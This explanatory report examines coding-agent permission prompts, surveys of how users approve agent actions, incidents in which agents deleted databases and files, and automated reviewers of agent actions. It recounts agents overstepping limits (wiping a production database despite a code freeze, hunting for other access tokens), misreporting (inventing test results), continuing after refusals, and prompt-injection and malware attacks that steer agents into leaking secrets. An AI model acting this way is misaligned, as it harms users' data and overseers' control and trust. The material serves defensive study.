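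People who miss errors also tend not to notice that they are inattentive. In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Surveys therefore call for caution, because respondents assess their own care. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions.

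### Which actions users look at closely

Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. About a third (33.6%) said they skim prompts, and 20.6% said they approve them by default.

Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the planted commands, even though the commands were clearly dangerous. A 97% approval rate alone would be consistent with a sensible policy of saving attention for risky requests, since a user could approve directory listings without reading them and still read every deletion. But testers following that policy should have caught the planted commands. The policy also depends on risky requests looking risky, and a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` does not. One interviewee described approving an action and then seeing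 the agent do something they hadn't expected.

Programmers who review an agent's code carefully may not read its permission prompts any more carefully than others do. Wu and colleagues asked respondents how carefully they reviewed the agent's code and how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or outside services. Among the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

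Wu and colleagues point out that a code reviewer examines a finished change and can come back to it, while a person answering a prompt has to predict the effect of an action that has not happened yet, often in the middle of other work. But respondents who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of what changed, were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny in four sensitive categories, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

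Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use does not seem to fully explain it. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy did not add safeguards to compensate. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its experienced and well-informed programmers read permission prompts closely.

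The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts of their habits, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and implausibly fast ones. The survey did not ask about stored allow rules, so some respondents may see few prompts for a given type of action. The researchers also note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. The survey did not measure fatigue within a session, which Wu and colleagues list as a hypothesis for later work. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's data is more direct evidence about such fatigue, though it has the weaknesses already described.

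### Clearer prompts, fewer prompts and standing rules

Three possible remedies are to word the prompts better, show fewer of them, and let users decide in advance through rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment relevant to all three. The 113 participants did not work in software, and they supervised a simulated personal assistant rather than a coding agent.

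The assistant took 18 actions over an imaginary day of email, travel and errands. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

Yan compared three designs. Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to participants for a decision. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

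| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time spent on permissions |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model screens, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who approved every action stopped about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. The plain wording can't be credited with the whole difference, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. Participants only had to supervise, whereas the testers were trying to write software. More than a third of the assistant's actions deserved a refusal, so participants were regularly reminded that refusing was sometimes right. Still, the result suggests that a catch rate as low as 13.6% is not inevitable, and that the rate depends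 on what people see and how often something is wrong.

Participants also seem to have judged whether an action was acceptable more than whether they had requested it. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, this group's blocking rate would have been 68%.

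Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not lead people to block more. This is weak evidence against the fatigue explanation, since even 18 prompts in about 11 minutes is a light load compared with a long coding session.

The rules gave the least protection, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because the participant approved them at the prompt and 15 because of an "allow" rule. Participants approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Yan cannot explain the difference, because the rules group saw prompts only in the categories where participants had chosen to be asked.

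Both of the actions that read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked them without interfering with the day's work. Yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known in advance that both actions would be overreach, and the "never" rules that participants did set blocked 11 necessary actions.

The result also bears on users who turn on Claude Code's bypass flag but keep an ask rule for `git push`. That rule protects them only if they answer its prompt correctly. They may well give a rare prompt more attention than one of hundreds, but Yan's experiment did not test this.

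No real money or data was at stake in the simulation. Yan added 19 people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rules group and the group that approved everything remained statistically significant, but the difference between the rules group and the model-screened group did not. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, including those with the weakest protection.

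### The chance to interrupt and the record of approval

Permission prompts may be useful even when users seldom refuse them. A prompt pauses the agent until someone answers, which gives the user a chance to interrupt, and the answer leaves a record of who approved the action.

Permission prompts are valuable because they let users stop a command before it runs. A delete command can finish in less than a second, so a user watching an agent run with the bypass flag on may see the mistake only after it has happened. A prompt usually waits, even if the user has left the room. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 52.3% check the result once the agent has finished and 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring. For these users, a prompt may be the only time they look at a command before it runs.

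Users who drop the prompts keep some control by interrupting the agent as it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer Claude Code users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

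Users' reasons for interrupting support the sceptical reading, at least on safety. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists is preventing a dangerous action, although Claude classified the interruptions, and the broader categories may include some that stopped dangerous actions. Users interrupt mainly to steer the work, so interruption is a poor substitute for a careful check before an irreversible command.

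An agent may also continue a task after the user refuses a prompt. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but continued the task, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. It may have found a legitimate alternative, or just another way to do what the user was trying to prevent.

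An organisation can record what an agent did without permission prompts, because a hook can log every tool call, even in `bypassPermissions` mode. Only 20% of respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit agent actions, while 57.9% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey want persistent information or audit logs.

A permission prompt adds to a command log a record that a particular person approved a particular action. This helps to establish who was at the keyboard and what was on the screen, but it is weak evidence that the person understood the command. In Anthropic's experiment, such a log would have shown 910 testers approving something clearly dangerous. Any later argument that the user consented to what the agent did has the same weakness.

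## What has gone wrong when agents acted without approval

Coding agents have deleted home directories and emptied live databases, in many cases without a person's approval. A permission prompt would have prevented the damage only if it had appeared, shown the danger and reached someone who refused. Public accounts often include little detail on these points, and many omit the permission mode.

### What 290 reports of file damage contain

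Zhong and colleagues took 205 of their 290 reports from GitHub issues, where users report faults in a program. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws (11). The reports cover 13 coding agents, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

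In 158 of the reports, an agent caused confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a flaw that had not yet caused any harm.

To find the causes, the researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, reviewed its labels and refined the label definitions. A report could have several causes. The model's behaviour was a cause in 168 reports, the agent program's limited safeguards in 218, and the user's review of actions in 105.

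Those 105 reports include two nearly opposite problems. In 80, actions ran under automatic approval. The researchers link this to users turning off prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt told the user too little about what the command would do. Six reports had both problems. More prompts might have helped in the 80, but in the 31 the user already had a prompt and could not judge the command from it.

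The other 185 reports did not involve user review. One reason is that agents do some things without asking for approval even in their ordinary settings. The versions of Codex, Cursor and OpenCode that the researchers examined all allowed any edit inside the project. With this access, agents have overwritten credential files and discarded work that the user had not yet committed to git.

In the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attack, agents overwrote files in 44%, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets in 17%. Among reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. A user who turns off the prompts therefore cannot rely on the agent to report its own mistakes. Among reports that give the outcome, 40% describe data that nobody could fully recover.

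### Why the reports give no accident rate

These reports can't give an accident rate, because people don't post about the sessions in which nothing went wrong. They also overrepresent whatever people find worth reporting. The agent recognised the harm and apologised in only 21% of the cases where its reaction is known, yet most of the incidents that made headlines in 2026 include an apology. There are 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub's Copilot, but the difference may reflect how many people use each tool and where they complain, rather than which is safer.

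Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in `bypassPermissions`. These figures are not comparable, so their closeness doesn't show that turning off the prompts adds almost no risk. The reports cover 13 programs over two years and include flaws that harmed nobody. Some users also turn on the flag only inside a container, where a deletion does little harm and hardly anyone would report it.

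Anthropic's usage data come closer to a rate, because they include ordinary sessions. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese trade-press article, reports from these data that severe harmful actions the user had not requested were more than twice as common under manual approval (6.3%) as in auto mode (2.4%). Severe here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The reported figures do not cover `bypassPermissions`. Users also choose their own mode, and if people who work on live systems tend to keep manual approval, their sessions would offer more chances for severe damage.

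A second collection of reports, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, comes from Cyera, which sells security software for AI agents. It presents 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. According to a Russian news item, РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera examined 7,246 public reports, of which 344 concerned companies. It found real damage in 137 cases, 65 of them through deleted data. Cyera estimates that mandatory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344. This holds only if the person would have refused, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely did.

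It is sometimes unclear whether an agent caused the damage. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated a claim by the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent had wiped a finished television season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead. The edit was lost in both accounts, and TV4's programme director said the backup system had failed.

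### Deleted home directories

A vendor's statement provides the clearest link between missing protections and lost files. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), described a handful of reports that the company's GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files. He said this happened most commonly when Codex had full access and ran with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review. The model tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder, but deleted the real home directory by mistake.

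Redefining `HOME` can be a sensible precaution because a test then writes its files to a disposable folder. The last step is to delete that folder. If the new value isn't in effect when that step runs, a command such as `rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes the user's own files.

An approval prompt would have given an attentive user some chance to notice `$HOME` in the command. But the command would have looked like the end of a routine clean-up, and its text would not have shown which folder `$HOME` pointed to at that moment. Codex's default sandbox would have been more reliable, because it would have protected the rest of the home directory whatever the variable was set to.

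Claude Code deleted a user's home directory in December 2025. @IT reports that the user had asked the agent to tidy up the packages in an old repository. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* traces the loss to the final characters of the delete command, `~/`, which stand for the home directory. The user lost years of project files, family photos and the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords. The drive had cleared the freed space by the time anyone attempted a recovery.

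An approval prompt would have shown the whole mistake, and a user who read the full command could have caught it. Claude Code's current check on critical directories also stops at such a command, even with the bypass flag on.

### A live database treated as a scratch copy

In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied a website's live database. Antipov (2026) retells the owner's account from Reddit in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The owner was reworking the site's comparison pages and had connected the agent directly to the database. The agent was allowed to run commands and to fix problems in the database's structure and contents on its own. Antipov says it could run dangerous commands there without manual confirmation, but he does not name a bypass flag.

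The agent was using Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure consistent with a program's code. It ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address as the value of `--shadow-database-url`. A shadow database is a scratch copy that Prisma empties before replaying the project's stored structural changes in it. Prisma therefore emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of changes.

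The reset affected all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews. Two tables disappeared because the outdated files did not define them. The agent then told the owner that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The site was a personal project. The owner could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

A prompt would probably have done little to prevent this. The word `diff` suggests a comparison that changes nothing, and no part of the command mentions deletion. To see the danger, the owner would have had to know what Prisma does to a shadow database and recognise the address as the live one. Antipov recommends requiring confirmation for all `prisma migrate` commands, which would have produced a prompt without making the danger clearer. The same mistake would not have damaged the site if the command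 had used a separate test database or a login that could only read the live one.

### 48,000 files behind directory links

In September 2026, a developer gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. The agent was to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The eleventh needed a fresh test copy, so the agent set out to delete the old one.

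The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location on the same computer, in this case the developer's live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the agent wrote its own Python script for the deletion, with a safeguard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. The safeguard did not cover junctions. In 103 seconds, the script deleted the 7,332 files it was supposed to delete and 48,218 live ones.

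The script also destroyed the stored contents and history in the local git repository. Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could not restore the files. The agent told the developer, "stop and read this. I broke something."

Reddit's automated summary of more than 1,400 comments described a consensus that the developer was at fault, mainly for not keeping a copy on a remote service such as GitHub. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* found no firm information on how many files the developer recovered. The whole account rests on one Reddit post, which has since been deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* presents the file deletion as an allegation.

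The press accounts do not name a permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code would normally have asked before running the script, unless the developer had stored an allow rule for Python, as many users have. But the prompt would have described deleting an old test copy, which was part of the job. Even a developer who opened the script would have found a safeguard against links, and would have seen the danger only if they knew that junctions get past it.

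Restricting the script to writing only to the test copy would have been more useful, provided the operating system enforced the limit on each file's real location. The remote copy that the commenters recommended would also have been more useful, because it would have preserved whatever the developer had uploaded, though it would not have prevented the deletion.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

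On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, both published accounts, so the incident is unusually well documented.

The agent, from the code editor Cursor, was running Claude Opus 4.6 in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the system for testing. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It found an access token for Railway in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in the account.

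The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the production volume and the backups Railway stored with it. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. When people arrived to collect rental cars the next morning, the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He also contacted legal counsel, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

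Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protection against destructive actions while relying on written rules that the model could ignore. He blamed Railway for accepting the deletion without confirmation, keeping backups beside the data, and issuing tokens whose permissions customers could not restrict. Railway disputed part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that customers could already create tokens for a single workspace or project, though he concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. He also says that Railway kept separate disaster backups off-site and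 that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

Both sides agree that the main gap was the lack of a recovery period for volumes deleted through Railway's API, the interface for programs. Those deletions took effect immediately, while a volume deleted through Railway's website remained recoverable for 48 hours. Railway's chief executive responded to Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But another customer had lost a volume the same way on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer that the API's documentation described the deletion as permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API.

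Crane does not say which of Cursor's run modes he was using. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all* lists three modes from around that time. Ask Every Time would have shown him the request before it ran. Run in Sandbox, the recommended mode, runs commands without asking in an isolated environment, so the outcome would have depended on whether that environment could reach Railway. Run Everything runs commands without approval or isolation. Cursor's *Run modes* describes a later set of modes in which an automated reviewer checks calls that run outside the sandbox, but Run Everything is still available with neither the reviewer nor the sandbox.

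The request included the word `volumeDelete`, so an approval prompt would have given the user a much better chance of noticing a deletion nobody had asked for than the Prisma command did. But the prompt would have identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and a user could easily make the same guess and approve.

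A narrower token might not have been enough either. The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, not what it can do there. If Crane needed the token for the production system's web addresses, a token limited to that system might still have been able to delete its volume. The 48-hour delay would have covered that case, whatever mode Cursor was in.

### Requests that the agent went beyond

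In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. The project was under a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change the program. According to @IT, Lemkin told the agent eleven times, in ordinary language, not to make changes. The agent treated recreating the database tables as the "cleanest fix" and wiped the production database, destroying more than 1,200 records.

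@IT does not mention a bypass setting. The freeze existed only as text for the model to follow. If the program had asked for approval before running the database command, Lemkin could have refused and the program would have enforced his refusal. He would have been more likely than most to refuse, since he had already said no eleven times. The agent could also have worked on a separate development database, with no access to the production one.

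In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He had asked it to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and gone to lunch, and he returned to a message from Claude admitting the deletion, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports. He later recovered the files through Dropbox.

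The deletion apparently ran while Baude was away, so he probably did not approve it at a prompt. A prompt would have paused the agent until he responded, and a request to delete files would have stood out in a job about page numbers.

### Malware that starts the victim's own agent

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of packages for Nx, a tool for managing large code repositories. @IT reports that the malicious code instructed AI agents on victims' machines to search for GitHub tokens and login keys, then sent out what they found. The malware started those agents with bypass flags, so they ran without permission prompts even if the user had always kept Claude Code in Manual mode.

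The flags let the malicious code use the agent as a search tool without the user noticing. They did not let it reach new files, because it already ran with the user's access. An organisation that blocks `bypassPermissions` in its managed settings would have stopped Claude Code from starting in that mode, and a detection rule like Elastic's could have raised an alert. Neither would have prevented the malware from searching the files by other means. The malware would have found less on machines that did not store long-lived keys.

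Other attacks rely on prompt injection. @IT cites a case that the security company Kaspersky reported, in which an agent built on OpenClaw read an email with hidden instructions and sent a private key to an outsider. An approval prompt could at least have shown the user the outgoing message.

### Sorting the failures

These incidents involve four kinds of failure, and some involve more than one. PocketOS's agent went beyond its task, apparently mistook a production volume for a staging one, and had a token with far more access than its purpose required.

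| Failure | Incidents | What a prompt could have shown | Missing barrier |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Mistaken target | Both home directories, the Prisma reset, the 48,000 files, PocketOS | An action that seems to fit the task, with the error in a detail | A sandbox, a separate test database or a copy elsewhere |
| Exceeded task | Replit, Baude's notes, PocketOS | An action that nobody requested | Enforced limits on what the agent could change |
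| Over-broad credential | PocketOS, the Prisma reset | The command, but not everything the credential permits | A credential with fewer rights, or a delay before deletion |
| Hostile instruction | Nx, the OpenClaw email | Nothing in the Nx attack, and an apparently ordinary request in the email case | Secrets stored out of the agent's reach |

An approval prompt is most useful when an agent exceeds its task, because the user knows what they asked for and needs little technical knowledge to spot an extra deletion. @IT describes another such case at Amazon's cloud division, where an agent fixing a minor bug deleted a live environment to rebuild it. When the agent has the right task but the wrong target, the user has to catch an error the model missed, usually with less information than the model had.

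The larger collection suggests that visible departures from the task may be more common than they appear from the headlines. Zhong and colleagues found 76 reports in which the model pursued a different goal from the user's, such as deleting files it was meant to archive, 50 in which it expanded the task, and 27 in which it interpreted the task correctly but misused a tool. In one of those 27, it tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the home directory instead.

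These labels only roughly match the categories in the table, and the text of a command does not always show that its goal is wrong. Still, many of the reports describe actions that a user could have recognised as wrong without knowing how junctions or shadow databases work, though it is less certain that the user would have been paying attention by then.

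## What can stand in for the human approver

A user who no longer answers permission prompts can compensate in two ways. They can limit what the agent can access and keep good backups, which reduces the damage a bad action can do. They can also have a second model evaluate actions in their place.

### Sandboxes and containers

A sandbox applies the same limits however the model words a command. According to OpenAI, Codex enforces these limits on macOS with the built-in Seatbelt feature. On Linux it combines `bwrap`, which restricts the files a command can access, with `seccomp`, which restricts the operating system functions it can use. A container encloses the whole agent program instead. It starts with its own files, and the user chooses which folders, keys and network connections to add.

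The agent can reach anything the user adds to the container. If someone copies in the key to a cloud account so the agent can test a program against it, the container still protects the family photos on the laptop but no longer protects the account. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with `--yolo` inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including the user's Codex credentials. It recommends this arrangement only for repositories the user trusts.

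Network access is the hardest of these permissions to keep narrow. In Codex's `workspace-write` mode, turning on the network gives commands unrestricted outbound access unless the user also turns on a separate proxy that allows only listed addresses. Even a short list can let data out, because a site the agent needs for downloads may also accept uploads. In auto mode, Claude Code narrows the permission further for sandboxed commands. The model lists the hosts a command needs, the automated reviewer evaluates them along with the command, and an approval opens those hosts for that command only.

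The cloud version of Codex runs a setup phase before the agent starts. This phase can use the network and the user's stored secrets to install what the project needs. OpenAI's system then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without a network connection. If the agent follows an injected instruction to leak secrets, it has fewer to find and usually nowhere to send them.

OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes how the company uses Codex internally. OpenAI supplements the sandbox with network policies, centrally managed settings and logs of the agent's actions, and the agent must stop for review before taking higher-risk actions.

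### Credentials and backups

The service that issues a credential enforces the credential's limits, so they hold in every permission mode, even when the agent is mistaken about what it is doing. Useful limits cover which systems the credential reaches, what it can do there and how long it lasts, and each addresses a different danger. For example, a one-hour expiry makes a credential of little use to someone who steals it the next day, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database within that hour.

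Some tasks need broad rights, such as changing a database's structure, which requires a login that can often delete tables as well. A separate test database avoids the problem because the agent can have full rights there, while a person or a fixed release process applies the finished change to the live system.

A narrow credential also protects little if the agent can reach a broader one, as it could at PocketOS. In a similar case from Anthropic's own incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. The reviewer in auto mode is supposed to block such searches, but the block would be unnecessary if the tokens were kept off the machine.

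Backups help when every other protection has failed, but only if the agent cannot destroy them too. The agent that deleted the 48,000 files also destroyed the local git history. A copy under a different account would survive such a mistake if that account's credentials were never on the agent's machine. Someone also has to test the backup by restoring from it occasionally, because backups can stop working without anyone noticing, as may have happened at TV4. A delay before deletion becomes permanent, like the 48 hours Railway introduced, also makes deleted data recoverable, but it does not protect against a command that overwrites data with something wrong.

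A backup can't undo a leak. The owner of a stolen key can revoke it, but no one can make a leaked customer list secret again.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model only for the actions that simpler checks leave undecided. Anthropic's documentation gives the order:

1. Claude Code applies the stored rules. A deny rule refuses the call, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule such as one for `npm test` approves it.
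2. It approves reading and file edits inside the project automatically. Writes to protected paths are an exception and go to the reviewer. The first time the agent's file tools read something outside the project, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow this.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to connected services.
4. If the reviewer blocks the call, the model receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

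While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends allow rules that could let any code run, such as a rule allowing every Python command. Many users have written such rules, which would otherwise exempt the riskiest commands from review. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a single yes-or-no answer under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, and only then, the model reasons about the call in a second stage before deciding. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 and now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

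Its default policy blocks production deployments and migrations, as well as commands that download and run a script in one step. It blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` if the conversation does not show what `VAR` contains, a precaution against mistakes like the one that emptied home directories under Codex. It also stops Claude from starting another agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

The policy now permits pushes to any branch of the current repository, including main, unless the content or the branch raises another concern. In March, the default rules blocked direct pushes to main. An organisation that chose auto mode in the spring may therefore be relying on a block that no longer exists, and would need an ask rule or server-side protection to restore the check.

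Users can add restrictions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the reviewer finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, so the instruction can disappear when Claude Code summarises a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. A non-interactive run usually has nobody to ask. Anthropic said in March that such a run would end at this point, but according to its current documentation, the blocked action does not run and Claude keeps working. An unattended agent can therefore keep trying other approaches after its twentieth block, though the reviewer still checks each attempt it would normally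 check.

### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the model's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Claude Code withholds the text the model writes about its actions from the reviewer, because the model could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion.

Claude Code withholds tool results from its reviewer for a different reason. Instructions injected into files, web pages or command output cannot affect a reviewer that never reads them. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to post the project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords, to an outside address "for validation". The reviewer receives the agent's attempt to send the passwords but not the instruction behind it, and blocks the attempt because the user never requested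 it.

A separate program scans tool results before the main model reads them and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an injected instruction. To succeed, an attack must get past the scan, get the main model to follow the injected instruction, and produce an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that has not seen that instruction.

If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, a reviewer that doesn't see tool results cannot tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing alternatives. The reviewer was worse at catching actions beyond the user's request when it also saw the model's messages and tool results. It caught the most when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

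A script that was in the project before the session began is harder to review. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer can judge the script because its text is part of a tool call. If Claude runs a `setup.py` that came with the repository, the contents appear only in a tool result, if at all, so the reviewer knows about as much as a person who sees `python3 setup.py` in a permission prompt.

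This description of the reviewer's input applies to reviews that Claude Code requests itself. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of the main model's requests. If the server reviews a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks the action.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex's Auto-review handles far fewer actions, because it reviews only those the sandbox does not already permit. These are typically requests to run a command outside the sandbox, reach the network, edit a file elsewhere on the machine or make a change through a connected service. Under the `never` policy, Codex makes no such requests, so Auto-review has nothing to review.

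The reviewer weighs the risk of the action against what the user has authorised. Under its policy, it allows low-risk and medium-risk actions that no rule forbids, requires clear authorisation for high-risk ones and refuses critical ones. Codex also refuses the action if the review fails, for instance because the reviewer's answer is unreadable or late.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
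| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Calls it judges | Most shell commands, web requests and service calls, and writes to protected paths | Requests that would otherwise need the user's approval |
| What it reads | User messages, tool calls and standing instructions | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
| Repeated blocks | After 3 in a row or 20 in total, permission prompts return | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn, the turn ends |
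| No usable verdict | The action does not run | The action does not run |

Because Auto-review reads tool results, it can check whether job `abc123` belongs to the user. It can also look at files before deciding, although OpenAI says it rarely does. Reading tool results and files also exposes it to injected text. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. OpenAI does not expect a system of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees.

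Broad allow rules are more dangerous here than in auto mode. If a rule lets every Python command run outside the sandbox, no request to run one reaches the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had such a rule. They also found one settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second agent without a sandbox or approvals.

In an illustration drawn from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. After the 7 refusals, the agent finds a safer alternative in 4 cases and stops to ask the user in 3. Under manual approval, the user would have answered 720 prompts. The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox get no review, so the default sandbox has to be strict enough to make them safe.

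### The vendors' own error rates

A reviewer can err by blocking something harmless or by missing something harmful. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reported measuring both errors on ordinary tool calls by its employees, real cases in which Claude had gone beyond a request, and artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
| :--- | :--- | ---: | ---: |
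| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond the request | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic could have used the stricter first stage alone, but that would have blocked about one ordinary call in twelve. With both stages, the false-alarm rate is 0.4%, or one wrongful block in every 250 calls, and the agent can often work around the block.

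Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of these figures for everyday work, since most publicly recorded incidents involved no attacker. It is also the least precise, because it is based on only 9 misses among 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

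In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a repository), and the reviewer took this to cover a force-push. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) likewise describes the risk from coding agents in general as one of authorisation rather than capability. A more capable reviewer might still misjudge what a vague request permits. The paper also objects that vendors' tests cover a single agent on a closed set of cases, so outsiders cannot check how representative those cases are.

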